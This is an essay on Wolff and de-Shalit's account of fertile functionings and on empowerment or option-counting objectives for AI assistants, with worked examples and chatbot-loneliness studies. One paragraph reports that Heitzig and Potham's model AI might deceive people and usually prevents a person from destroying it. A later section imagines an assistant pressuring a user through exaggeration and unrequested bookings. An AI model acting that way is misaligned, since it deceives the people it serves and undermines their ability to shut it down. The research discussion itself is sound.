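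Cunha and Heckman also report a simulation of children whose mothers were in the lowest tenth for skills. An early programme, modelled on the Perry Preschool project in the United States, raised the children's skills by the time they started school. A second programme started in adolescence and cost 35 per cent more. A balanced programme cost as much as the adolescent one but spread the money over childhood in the best way.

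| Programme | Finished high school (%) | Entered college (%) | Convicted of a crime (%) | Received welfare (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 4 | 23 | 18 |
| Early only | 66 | 13 | 17 | 9 |
| Adolescent only | 64 | 12 | 18 | 10 |
| Balanced | 91 | 38 | 11 | 3 |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison because those programmes cost the same. The balanced programme has a larger budget than the early one, which may explain some of its advantage. These figures are also predictions from a model, and no trial has produced the 91 per cent figure. Early spending does not always have clear benefits, as the Baby's First Years trial of cash payments illustrates.

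More recent evidence partly supports the model. VoxChina's *Conceptual and Empirical Understanding of the Dynamics of Skill Formation* reports on China REACH, a randomised trial of an early childhood programme that children entered at different ages. The researchers found dynamic complementarity, though its extent varied among children, and they recommend identifying the children for whom it has the greatest scope.

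Wolff and de-Shalit take the model to suggest that a government should follow up a fertile functioning instead of expecting its benefits to spread unaided. Cunha and Heckman cite evidence that minority children in Head Start, an American preschool programme, did less well after they left and returned to disadvantaged surroundings. Similarly, a language course may help an immigrant much more if she can then train for a job.

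### Greatest need or greatest effect

The example of the two teenagers also illustrates an objection. If a government puts money where it has the widest effects, it may help people who need it less. Cunha and Heckman see no conflict between fairness and efficiency in early childhood, when disadvantaged children benefit most from extra help, but they accept that the two conflict later. They write that in the extreme case where late investment cannot replace early investment at all, "on efficiency grounds, early disadvantages should be perpetuated".

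Agencies that run job programmes face the same temptation. *Education and active labour market policy complementarities in promoting employment* describes "cream-skimming", in which agencies reserve their more effective programmes for people who seem likely to return to work. An agency that did this could report excellent results while neglecting its least skilled clients.

Wolff and de-Shalit use military triage to discuss the conflict. Army doctors with few supplies saved them for soldiers whom treatment could return to the fighting, and did not treat those who would probably die anyway or would recover unaided. Absolute priority for the worst off would instead require the doctors to spend everything on the most badly wounded, as long as there was any prospect of benefiting them.

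Wolff and de-Shalit accept that this could be hugely inefficient, but they think people give up too soon. A social worker told them that standard therapies for young drug addicts relied on conversation, which was useless with people in constant crisis. He tried methods that did not involve talking, and several were cheap and, by his account, very successful. Wolff and de-Shalit infer that a government can give priority to the worst off partly by paying for research into better ways of helping them. They also argue that abandoning people deprives them of a sense of belonging, which makes them even harder to help. They think only extreme inefficiency should override the claims of the worst off.

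The appeal to research is sensible but could become an excuse for delay, since a government might fund pilot schemes for years while most addicts received nothing. A better safeguard is to identify the worst off first and then ask which functionings are fertile for them. Average effects can be misleading because complementarity may make a functioning most fertile for people who already have a lot.

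The government still has to decide how much efficiency to give up. Suppose one programme would give 20 units of benefit to fairly comfortable people and another would give 15 to the worst off. If gains to the worst off count one and a half times as much, the second programme is better, by 22.5 to 20. Wolff and de-Shalit's view implies a much higher weight, though they do not propose a figure.

Wolff and de-Shalit also separate the government's decisions from those of its agencies. A surgeon with one donated heart and two patients should choose on medical grounds, without considering which patient has more friends. But when the government decides whether the hospital should perform transplants at all, it should consider whether they are an efficient way to help those who are worst off overall. The government may also give people with several disadvantages more help in one area than it gives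 people who are worse off in that area but much better off overall. Wolff and de-Shalit insist that this extra help is justified only if it is likely to reduce the other disadvantages, not as compensation for them.

### Friendship as a means

Another objection is that this kind of calculation treats friendship as a means to health and employment. People do not usually make friends to improve their health, and we would think less of someone who did.

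Wolff and de-Shalit can reply that they consider belonging one of the most important functionings in its own right. In the worked example, the affiliation programme would still provide 10 units of affiliation even if it affected nothing else. Members also need not share the government's reasons. A council may subsidise a chess club because it hopes to reduce depression, while people go because they like chess and one another.

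The objection has more force against a council that judges the club only by its wider effects. If the members had become good friends but were no healthier than before, the council might close the club. To avoid this, it should count friendship itself as a result, for instance by asking members whether they have made friends.

### Help that humiliates

Even well-chosen help can harm the people who receive it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson imagines a State Equality Agency that writes to ugly and socially awkward citizens, explains that nobody wants their company and offers them money as consolation. Wolff and de-Shalit distinguish two faults in this policy. Money is unlikely to bring friendships worth having, so it is the wrong remedy, and the letter is humiliating.

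A policy can provide a suitable remedy and still humiliate the people it helps. Food vouchers are a suitable remedy for hunger, but people can feel ashamed to produce them in a shop. Means tests subject the poor to intrusive questions that others never face. Even admitting to oneself that one lacks other people's talents can damage self-respect. On Wolff and de-Shalit's theory, this shame is a loss of affiliation and emotional well-being. They also think lacking affiliation is corrosive, so they have to take seriously the possibility that a badly designed programme does more harm than good.

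The indexing method produces an official list of the worst off, and Pratt and Hyder acknowledge that the term "worst-off" may offend the people it describes. But the treasury needs only general information about groups to set budgets, so nobody has to be told that they are among the worst off.

Governments can also choose forms of help that do not single people out. Wolff and de-Shalit distinguish four kinds of remedy. For someone who cannot climb stairs, a government could pay for surgery (personal enhancement), give her cash compensation, give her a wheelchair that she may use but not sell (targeted resource enhancement), or require buildings to have ramps (status enhancement). Status enhancement improves what a person can do by changing laws, customs or her surroundings. She can use a ramp without proving to an official that she needs it.

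But changing customs can take a long time. If Leah's town had expected less of women as wives and more as students, she might have finished school. Wolff and de-Shalit admit that such a change would now do more for other girls than for her.

Universal benefits also avoid singling people out. Wolff and de-Shalit mention British child benefit, which at the time went to rich and poor mothers alike. But if one household in ten needs £20 a week, paying every household costs ten times as much as paying only those in need. Wolff and de-Shalit also suggest giving everyone some food vouchers and giving poor people more, which may remove the stigma, though perhaps not if shopkeepers can see who has the most.

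Wolff and de-Shalit think that how a government acts matters more than which areas of life it enters, even for loneliness, which some people would say is too private for the state to be involved in. They consider a shy person who has never been comfortable with strangers and whose spouse suddenly dies. It would be absurd to tax people with friends to pay this person compensation, but that is only an objection to cash. A club open to everyone could provide company without requiring the person to tell an official that they are lonely.

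## Counting options as a measure of freedom and a goal for AI

Wolff and de-Shalit need a list of important functionings, and some idea of their weights, to say who is worst off. Some economists have tried to measure freedom by counting a person's options, without judging which ones matter. AI researchers have since adopted similar measures as a goal for assistants to pursue when their users' preferences are unknown.

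### Three axioms that lead to counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990) gave the best-known argument for counting in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*. They compare sets of options from which a person can choose one. Write A ≽ B if set A offers at least as much freedom of choice as set B, A ≻ B if it offers more, and A ~ B if the two offer the same amount. Their axioms are:

1. Indifference between no-choice situations: {x} ~ {y} for any options x and y. Someone with a single option has no choice, whatever the option is.
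2. Strict monotonicity: {x, y} ≻ {x} if x and y are different. Two options offer more freedom than one.
3. Independence: if x belongs to neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}. Adding the same new option to both sets does not change which offers more freedom.

If the ranking is also transitive, these axioms imply that A ≽ B exactly when A contains at least as many options as B. The proof first shows that sets of the same size tie. By the first axiom, this is true of sets with one option. Now suppose that it is true of all sets with n options, and consider two sets with n + 1. If they share an option, removing it leaves two sets with n options each. These tie, so by independence the original sets tie too. If the two sets have nothing in common, replacing one member of the first with a member of the second gives a third set that shares an option with each. The third set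 therefore ties with both, and by transitivity they tie with each other.

We still have to show that an extra option always adds freedom. By the second axiom, {x, y} ≻ {x}, and by independence, this ranking still holds when we add the same further options to both sides. So any set offers more freedom than it would with one option fewer, and larger sets always rank above smaller ones.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this a "naive principle". Their theorem can be used to argue against the axioms as well as for counting, since anyone who finds the conclusion absurd has to reject at least one axiom.

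Sen finds it absurd to measure freedom by counting options. Suppose one woman can choose among three jobs she would hate, and another among three she would love. If we only count their options, they are equally free. Sen objects that a set of dreadful options is not as good as an equally large set of fine ones, and that we cannot judge how much freedom people have without considering what they value. His objection applies even to the first axiom, which implies that a woman whose only option is a dreadful job is as free as one whose only option is an excellent job.

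A defender of counting could reply that the theorem concerns only the amount of choice, and that the two women do have the same amount. This reply is consistent, but it makes the count much less useful. A government or an assistant has to decide which options to give people, and the quality of the jobs matters to that decision.

Independence has implausible results even when the options are equally good. Suppose Ann can get to work only by train and Bill only by a blue bus, so neither has any choice. If a red bus starts to serve both, independence implies that they still have equal freedom, but Ann can now choose between a train and a bus, while Bill can choose only the colour of his bus. Economists have therefore proposed other measures, such as how widely the options range, or the number of options whose removal would make a person less free. Range and number sometimes rank two sets in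 opposite orders, so anyone who cares about both needs a rule for combining them.

### Helping someone whose goal is unknown

An AI assistant that tries to guess its user's goal may guess wrong. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that controls four doors. A woman wants to go through door C, but the robot thinks she wants door B and opens only that one. If it had tried to increase the number of places she could reach, it would have opened both. Opening door A or D would have added nothing, because A is too narrow for her and D leads to the same place as C. This approach avoids some double counting because it counts the situations a person can bring about, not the means of reaching them.

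Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, give a more general reason. People with very different goals often need the same things to reach them, such as money or an open door. The paper cites a mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues that the best plan for most possible goals keeps more options open in environments with certain symmetries. An assistant that increases someone's options is therefore likely to help her, whatever she wants. This is a good reason to keep options open when we know nothing about a person, but many of those possible goals are ones that nobody has.

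### Empowerment

The usual measure in this research is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the greatest amount of information that a sequence of a person's actions can carry about the state that results from them. If s is her present state, A a sequence of T actions and S the state after the last of them, her empowerment is

E(s) = max I(A; S | s), where I(A; S | s) = H(S | s) − H(S | A, s).

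H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is our uncertainty about the resulting state before we know what she does, and the second is our uncertainty once we know. The difference is how much we learn about the result from knowing her actions. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions, including at random.

In a deterministic world, her actions determine the resulting state, so the second term is zero. If she can reach n states, the first term is at most log₂ n, and it equals log₂ n when all n are equally likely. She can make them equally likely by picking one sequence of actions for each state and choosing among these sequences with equal probability. Her empowerment is therefore log₂ n. Because log₂ n rises with n, empowerment ranks her situations in the same order as a count of reachable states.

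For example, suppose a person on a large grid can move one square up, down, left or right, or stay where she is. In two moves she has 25 possible sequences of actions, but they lead to only 13 different squares, so her empowerment is log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits. In a corner she can reach only 6 squares, which gives about 2.6 bits. If obstacles block every move, she can reach only the square she is on, so her empowerment is log₂ 1, or zero.

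Empowerment differs from a plain count of possible results when chance plays a part. If each of two buttons turns on either a red or a green light at random, the count is two, but empowerment is zero because the choice of button doesn't affect which light comes on.

### The first experiments

Du and colleagues tested the idea on a grid where a simulated person was trying to reach a goal. She was surrounded by blocks that only an assistant could move, and the assistant did not know her goal. Over 100 trials that began with her in the centre, an assistant that maximised her empowerment always enabled her to succeed, in 4.8 steps on average. An assistant that inferred her goal from her movements did better when it considered only two possible goals and one was correct: she always succeeded, in about 2.6 steps. But she succeeded only half the time when it treated every square as a possible goal,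 and 55 per cent of the time when the true goal was missing from its list of two. In the failures, the assistant put a block on the goal and she waited beside it, so the assistant could learn nothing more from her movements.

They also recruited 20 people to play *Lunar Lander*, a difficult game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot could override the player's controls but could not see the flags. Computing empowerment during play would have taken too long, so Du and colleagues rewarded the copilot for a rough substitute, the variety of positions the craft could reach. With this reward, players landed successfully 33 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent when the copilot learned without it. Players also agreed more strongly that the copilot made parts of the task easier. They reported more control over the craft, but that difference was not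 statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions.

When Du and colleagues gave the reward for variety too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. This is an early sign of a serious problem, because a hovering craft can still go almost anywhere and landing gives up those options, even though the player wants to land.

Franzmeyer and colleagues used a simpler measure, the number of states that another agent, the "leader", could reach within a given number of steps. A helper can estimate this by watching the leader, whereas estimating empowerment requires a simulator in which to try out the leader's actions. In one test, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that kept a door open. The helper learned to do this if it looked far enough ahead. In another test, the apple was in a dead end. Helpers that looked only a short way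 ahead sometimes blocked the entrance, because the leader would have few places to go from inside. Helpers that looked further ahead kept out of the way.

In two more complex games, Franzmeyer and colleagues replaced the count with a measure of how varied the leader's next move was. One game required two players to stand on different sides of an apple before either could eat it. The leader did about as well with a helper trained on this measure as with one trained on the leader's own rewards. In a game of tag, helpers trained on the measure protected the leader better than those trained on the leader's rewards, perhaps because they received more frequent feedback. But every leader was a simulated agent with a simple goal, so these results are only weak evidence about helping people.

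### Influence that people actually use

Empowerment, as originally defined, measures how much influence a person could have if she chose her actions to maximize it, which hardly anyone does. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses "effective empowerment", which measures how much information her actions carry about future states given how she really behaves. The assistant learns to estimate this from records of past play, which makes the method practical in larger environments.

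They tested it in *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. One cook was a program trained to imitate human players, and the other was the assistant. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 points when the assistant used the new method, 69 when it acted at random, and 5 when it used Du and colleagues' method. The new method also did best in the other two kitchens, though all the scores were low in one of them. Myers and colleagues did not test it with real people.

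They also prove a connection between effective empowerment and getting what one wants. If E is a person's effective empowerment, J the average reward she obtains, and β a measure of how reliably she chooses better actions over worse ones, then over a sufficiently long horizon

√E ≤ (β/e) J,

where e is about 2.718. High empowerment therefore guarantees her a certain average reward. But J is an average over possible goals, and the proof assumes that these goals cover all states uniformly, as if she were no more likely to want a friend than a heap of gravel. Even if that were true, an assistant could do well on average and still obstruct the one goal she has. Myers and colleagues give a good example of their own. A couple who have a child can go to far fewer places on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that tries to stop people from having children.

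### Reliable options and manageable menus

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, take their inspiration from Sen's capability approach and measure power by the goals a person can attain. For each possible goal g, they estimate the probability C(g) that she would attain it if she tried, with a discount for delay. Her power in bits is then

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

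where the sum is over all possible goals and ζ is greater than 1. They suggest ζ = 2. If she can be sure of attaining any one of k goals without delay, this is log₂ k, just as for a plain count.

The exponent gives extra weight to reliable options. Suppose one person can be sure of attaining either of two goals, while another can try for any of four but would succeed only half the time. Adding up the probabilities gives 2 for both. But with ζ = 2, the first person's power is log₂ (1 + 1), or 1 bit, and the second's is log₂ (4 × ¼), or 0 bits. This addresses part of Wolff and de-Shalit's complaint that theories of freedom neglect whether people can count on what they have. The answer is only partial because C(g) is the chance of attaining a goal, and someone can attain a goal such as finding a home without being able to keep it.

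Heitzig and Potham also allow for mistakes. A person with more options is more likely to choose the wrong one by accident, so beyond some number, extra options make her less able to get what she wants. On one common model of mistakes, the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β again measures how reliably she chooses. For β = 2 and ζ = 2 this is about 6. She then picks the option she wants about 60 per cent of the time, and has about 1.1 bits of power. With either 2 options or 20 she would have only about 0.6 bits. An assistant that maximised ordinary empowerment would offer her as many options as possible.

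These results are about small mathematical models, and Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach. They have found some possible faults themselves. Their AI might deceive people about one another's intentions if false beliefs helped them attain their goals. In one of their models, it usually prevents a person from destroying it, because she would then lose its help permanently.

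### Whose options the assistant increases

An assistant that increases one person's options may reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant on a grid of 25 squares with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer and serve the user's goal. They tested whether the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each level of ability.

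| What the assistant could do | Layouts where the bystander lost empowerment: maximising the user's empowerment (%) | Layouts where the bystander lost empowerment: inferring the user's goal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43 | 49 |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56 | 61 |
| Move any box from a distance | 31 | 58 |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27 | 96 |

In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on it. In another, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, which the assistant never moved because the user had no reason to go there. An assistant that inferred the user's goal did at least as much harm as one that counted options, so these harms are not unique to counting options. The difference was largest when the assistant could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues think the assistant that inferred goals treated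 the bystander's movements as interference, while the one that counted options had already allowed for them when it estimated the user's options.

They then tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's, with equal weight. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the new version improved the bystander's position in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals.

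A simple sum also allows large gains for one person to outweigh another's loss of all choice. Heitzig and Potham prevent this by combining people's power with the formula P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), which gives more weight to those who have least. With ξ = 1, P is 1 if two people have 2 bits each. If one has 4 bits and the other none, the sum of their bits is the same but P is about −0.09. A higher ξ protects the weakest more. With ξ = 2, no increase in the power of three people with 1 bit each could make up for taking the only bit a fourth person has.

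### Eight trivial options and a friend

Sen's objection would remain even if options were distributed fairly. Suppose Edith has a free afternoon, and her AI assistant can make one of two arrangements. It can set up her television to show any of eight channels, none of which interests her much, or book a minibus to take her to see a friend, to the library or to the park. Whichever arrangement it makes, every option is certain to be available, and she can choose only one.

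The television gives her log₂ 8, or 3 bits, and the minibus gives her log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. An assistant that maximised the count would set up the television. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives the same two figures, because one of their axioms, neutrality, requires it to treat all goals alike. (These figures stop at the end of the afternoon, and over a longer period seeing a friend might itself lead to more options.)

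Grouping similar options together works only if the trivial options happen to be alike. The eight channels could be counted as one option, watching television, in which case the assistant would count one against three and book the minibus. But if the eight options were quite different trivial ways to spend an afternoon, such as sorting buttons or counting passing cars, the count would again be eight to three.

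Allowing for reliability does not solve the problem either. If each trivial option worked only half the time, the sum in Heitzig and Potham's formula would be 8 × ¼, or 2, and the three reliable destinations would score higher, at 3. But they would still score 3 if the minibus went to a car park instead of to Edith's friend, because the formula ignores how much each destination matters to her.

Judging each set by its best option instead would rank the minibus higher, because seeing the friend is presumably better than any television channel. But Edith would then lose nothing if the assistant cancelled the trips to the library and the park, so this measure leaves out the freedom that the count was supposed to capture.

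Heitzig and Potham make the more promising suggestion of weighting each goal by the probability that the person has it. If all eleven goals are equally likely, the television still scores higher, with 8/11 to the minibus's 3/11. But suppose the assistant thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Edith wants to see her friend, a 10 per cent chance for each of the other two destinations, and a 30 per cent chance for the eight channels together. The minibus then scores 0.7 and the television 0.3.

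This would meet Sen's objection in Edith's case, but the assistant would now need to know something about what she wants, and the method's main attraction was that it didn't require this. An assistant that estimated the weights from her habits can also get them wrong. If Edith has watched television every afternoon since her friends moved away, it would conclude that she usually wants to watch television. How often people pursue a goal is a poor guide to how much it matters to them, especially if they have had little chance to pursue anything else.

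### What counts as an option

Even the number three depends on how we describe the afternoon. If we count seeing the friend at home, in a café and in six other places as separate options, the minibus offers ten, more than the television. The designer of a computer game has already decided what counts as a different state, but in ordinary life somebody still has to. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a poor choice of possible goals, or of how finely to divide the world, could mislead the AI. It is hard to decide sensibly without some view of which differences matter to people.

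London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, include such a view from the start. They equate a person's freedom with her capability set, but they consider only functionings relevant to some plausible plan of life. They also criticise an earlier definition of assistance because an assistant could satisfy it by helping someone pursue a trivial goal. On their account, Edith's assistant would have little reason to care about the eight channels. But they do not intend for anyone to program their model into a machine, and they expect anyone who tries to face serious ethical and technical difficulties.

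Heitzig and Potham prefer neutrality partly because a list of fundamental capabilities is hard to compile and an AI would need a deep understanding of human life to apply it. This is a reasonable worry, but neutrality also involves a judgement about what matters, since it gives a television channel the same weight as a friend. Few people would agree with that judgement.

An AI can also weaken someone's control over her life without removing any of her options. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use AI assistants, treats acting in line with one's values as central to empowerment. An AI that replaces a person's value judgements with its own may disempower her, even if it is meant to help. For instance, someone short of time who cares about a forest may ask an AI to write her comment for a public consultation. If the comment puts economic growth first and she sends it without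 much thought, she has acted against her values, although she was free to write something else.

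## Should an AI aim at fertile functionings?

An AI assistant that only counts how many options a person has would have no reason to prefer a friend to a television channel. The capability approach could give it a reason, and several writers have used that approach in AI ethics. None of them seems to have proposed that an AI should aim at fertile functionings, so the argument for doing so applies Wolff and de-Shalit's theory, which they wrote with governments in mind, to AI.

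### Capabilities in AI ethics

London and Heidari gave a formal account in 2023 of what it takes for an AI system to benefit someone. They start from the person's capability set, Q, which contains the combinations of functionings open to her. Q* contains the combinations in Q that keep her at or above a minimum level of every fundamental capability, such as the ten on Nussbaum's list. M contains those that are best by her own considered values, meaning that no other combination in Q is better in one respect and at least as good in the rest. To benefit her, an AI system must not empty Q*, and for every combination in M it must leave her one that is at least as good.

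On this account, a system benefits her only weakly if it adds an unimportant option. A voice-controlled speaker, for example, lets her play music without finding her phone. The system benefits her meaningfully only if it improves Q* or M, as a meal planner might for an older man with a failing memory who wants to keep living alone. But London and Heidari consider people only at the time they deal with the system. They note that people acquire skills such as reading by practising them, but they leave out how actions and capabilities affect one another over a whole life, and fertile functionings matter because of these later effects.

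In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) call an AI tool ethically controversial if it damages any of Nussbaum's central capabilities. They advise designers to look at conversion factors, the personal, social and environmental conditions that determine whether someone can use a tool to do what she values. *CARE* (2026) applies the capability approach to AI tools for sexual and reproductive health. It recommends judging these tools by what users can be and do rather than by how much people use them.

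These proposals mostly provide standards for judging AI systems. Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, distinguishes such work from attempts to build ethical commitments into a system's data, training and model. Making fertile functionings an AI's target would be an attempt to build them in, which requires much more exact instructions.

### One case, three targets

Suppose Denise, fifty-two, moved to a new town for a payroll job and has just lost it. She has enough savings for three months' rent, and her colleagues were almost the only people she knew there. She asks an AI assistant what to do.

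An assistant that maximised the number of options she had might put her on every recruitment site, find 64 vacancies around the country and send her the prospectuses of a dozen colleges. It would count a job she would hate, 200 miles away, the same as one she would love. If it allowed for mistakes, as Heitzig and Potham suggest, it would shorten the list, but it would still have no basis for choosing which vacancies to keep.

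An assistant that aimed at achieved functionings would try to get her a job, housing and company as soon as possible. If its designers judged it by her situation after a month, its best plan might be a temporary night job in a warehouse. The wages would pay her rent, and the assistant could chat with her in the afternoons. But the contract would end after ten weeks, and until then she would be asleep when employers hold interviews and most people are free to meet.

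An assistant that aimed at secure fertile functionings would also ask what would last and what would lead to other things. It might begin with the benefits she can claim and a letter to her landlord, because losing her home would endanger everything else. It would still show her vacancies, though fewer, and might then suggest that she try a job club that meets near her flat and ring two former colleagues who have found work elsewhere. The experiments on LinkedIn found that fairly distant acquaintances often help people to change jobs.

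The last two assistants might give much the same advice if the designers judged achievements after a year, but they would still differ over security. Suppose Denise takes the night job and the warehouse happens to renew her contract every ten weeks. The advice was fine if judged by her achievements. But she could not sign a lease or plan a holiday that year, and she might have spent it in a steadier job.

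### Why aim at what lasts and spreads

An assistant usually advises someone briefly and cannot deal with each problem that comes up later, so it has good reason to favour help that keeps working after the conversation ends. If Denise makes a friend at the job club, the friend may later tell her about a vacancy, lend her a car or notice that she is becoming depressed.

Affiliation also has the advantage of being good according to most theories of well-being. Hedonists value friendship because it is pleasant. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, friendship is good for the many people who want friends, and most lists of objective goods include it. The assistant can therefore help Denise find company without knowing which of these theories is true. People with very different aims have reason to want affiliation, so aiming at it provides some of the protection against wrong guesses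 that Heitzig and Potham sought from neutrality, without treating a friend as equal to a television channel.

This protection is incomplete because some people want to be left alone. It also supports affiliation as a good in itself more than as a fertile functioning. The claim that friends will bring Denise other benefits depends on the evidence, which is good for protection against depression but much weaker for physical health.

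### Counting options for longer

A defender of counting could object that our option-counting assistant looked only at the present. If secure housing and friends lead to more options later, an assistant that counts options far enough ahead will favour them.

Suppose we could measure Denise's options in bits each month, where 6 bits means 64 options she could reliably take up. With invented numbers, her prospects under two plans might look like this:

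| Plan | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply everywhere | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 22 |
| Secure her home and meet people | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 30 |

Under the first plan, she loses heart as rejections arrive and her savings run out. An assistant that added up the first three months would choose this plan, by 15 to 12, but one that added up all six would choose the other, by 30 to 22. The result also depends on how much the assistant discounts the future. If each month counts for 30 per cent less than the one before, applying everywhere again scores higher, by 13.3 to 12.8.

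Heitzig and Potham do not simply add up bits over time. They give extra weight to periods in which people have little power. For one person whose future is certain, and with the relevant parameters set to 1, their measure is

L = −log₂ Σ γᵗ 2^(−Iₜ),

where Iₜ is her power in bits after t months and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.7, which is the same 30 per cent discount, applying everywhere scores 2.23 and the other plan 2.35. Their measure favours the second plan because it avoids the months in which Denise has hardly any options.

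Heitzig and Potham's earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), gives another reason for a long count to favour fertile functionings. In its model, a person's ability to choose well can depend on her situation, so an AI that maximises her power has an incentive to put her in situations where she makes better decisions. If Denise thinks more clearly once she no longer fears eviction, the AI has a reason to secure her home.

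So the assistant will often recommend the same thing under either target, and this is a serious reply. But to predict the figures for months four to six, the assistant has to know that a secure home and new acquaintances lead to other opportunities. It would need the same causal knowledge to aim at fertile functionings directly, so counting loses much of its simplicity over a long horizon.

Under a long count, friendship also matters only for the options it produces. The assistant would be indifferent between Denise having 6 bits a month with friends and 6 bits without them. It may still discourage her from making commitments, such as accepting a permanent job she loves, because that closes off the other 63 vacancies. The job might open up new options in time, but she shouldn't need that to justify taking it.

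### What the assistant can know about one person

Even researchers with good data disagree about which functionings are fertile, and a fairly small error in the estimates can change which programme a town should choose. An assistant has a further problem, because an average may not apply to the person it is advising. Suppose a job club makes 60 of every 100 members more confident and the other 40 less confident. A council could reasonably fund the club, but recommending it to Denise would be bad advice if she dreads speaking in groups.

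But unlike the council, the assistant can ask her whether she likes groups, has a car or has fallen out with the colleague it was about to suggest. Many of these facts are conversion factors in Ratti and Graves's sense, and the assistant may learn more about whether the club would help her from a few questions than from another study of the average member. It can also suggest something small, such as one phone call, and see how it goes.

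Feedback will not correct every mistake, because friendships take months to form and Denise may have stopped using the assistant by then. Errors also matter more when one system advises many people. A careers adviser who wrongly believes in job clubs misleads a few hundred clients, but a widely used assistant could send millions to them. Designers should therefore be especially wary of building in a detailed theory of what leads to what.

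Because the assistant is uncertain which functionings are fertile, it has a reason to prefer those that are valuable even if they turn out not to be. A new friendship would be valuable to Denise even if the friend never heard of a vacancy, whereas spending the same months on an unpleasant networking course would benefit her little if the assistant had overestimated its effect on her prospects.

### Advice and pressure

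Suppose Denise says she doesn't want to meet anyone this month. An assistant that aims to increase affiliation has a reason to try to change her mind. It could keep bringing up the subject, make the club sound better than it is, or book her a place and tell her people are expecting her.

London and Heidari provide a test for such cases. They discuss a man so absorbed in conversation that he boards the wrong train, and whose friend drags him off it. They think one may override a competent adult's choice for his own good only under four conditions:

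1. One knows what he would choose if he were well informed and considered the matter by his own values.
2. He doesn't know some fact that would lead him to choose it.
3. There is no way to tell him in the circumstances.
4. The means used do not burden him more than the risk of missing what he would have chosen.

An assistant that gives advice will almost never meet the third condition, because it is already talking to the person. If it thinks Denise underestimates how much company would help her, it can tell her so, and she can disagree. The assistant may also be wrong about what she would choose on reflection, and London and Heidari expect such mistakes to be common.

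Their distinction between considered values and passing preferences could become an excuse for pressure. Denise may value friendship on reflection and refuse an invitation only because she feels low today. But she may also have decided, after some thought, that she needs a month to herself, and the assistant may not be able to tell which from one short message. It is safer to let her set the terms in advance. London and Heidari mention people who install software before they go out drinking to stop themselves from sending messages they would regret. Similarly, Denise could ask the assistant to remind her every Friday to ring someone, and cancel the reminders whenever she likes.

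Designers also shouldn't judge the assistant by how many calls Denise makes. Like the wife who could leave her husband, she may benefit from being able to call a former colleague even if she never does. Counting calls would also reward the assistant for nagging her.

### When a chatbot counts as company

An assistant can also score well on a measure of affiliation without giving people what makes affiliation valuable. Suppose its designers assess it by asking users whether they have someone to talk to. The assistant could improve the answers by helping users make friends, which is slow and may fail, or by being pleasant to talk to. Ratti and Graves point out that technology can change what people take a capability to be, as social media have done with personal relationships. If people began to count a chatbot as someone to talk to, the answers would improve even if nobody had made a friend.

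Experiments can test whether a chatbot's company has the benefits of affiliation. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

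At the end of the four weeks, participants were slightly less lonely than at the start, but they also socialised slightly less with other people. One would expect both changes if the chatbot relieved loneliness while replacing human company. But the study had no group without a chatbot, so, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge, something else may have caused the changes, such as holidays or the season.

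Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and became more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for differences at the start. Participants chose how long to talk, so we can't conclude that the extra time caused these outcomes. Someone whose closest friend moved away during the second week might have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more as a result.

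The researchers did assign the type of conversation at random. People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who talked about whatever they liked, but less dependent on the chatbot. People who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who used text, though these advantages faded with heavy use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, adds that people who were already highly dependent after the first week became less so with the expressive voice than with text.

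These comparisons are less reliable than they look because the researchers adjusted for time spent talking, which the assignment itself affected. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the expressive voice. Adjusting for something the treatment changed can distort the treatment's apparent effect. Most participants were also unlike Denise. More than half were married or in a relationship, and about 70 per cent had never used a companion chatbot, which is designed to act as a friend or partner.

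*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included a comparison group, which the MIT and OpenAI study lacked. For three weeks, some participants spent at least ten minutes a day with a companion chatbot while others played word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect on their relationships. But the chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with other people after one week (1.95 against 1.46) and after two (1.94 against 1.49). The chatbot may have encouraged them to look for company, or reminded them of what they were missing.

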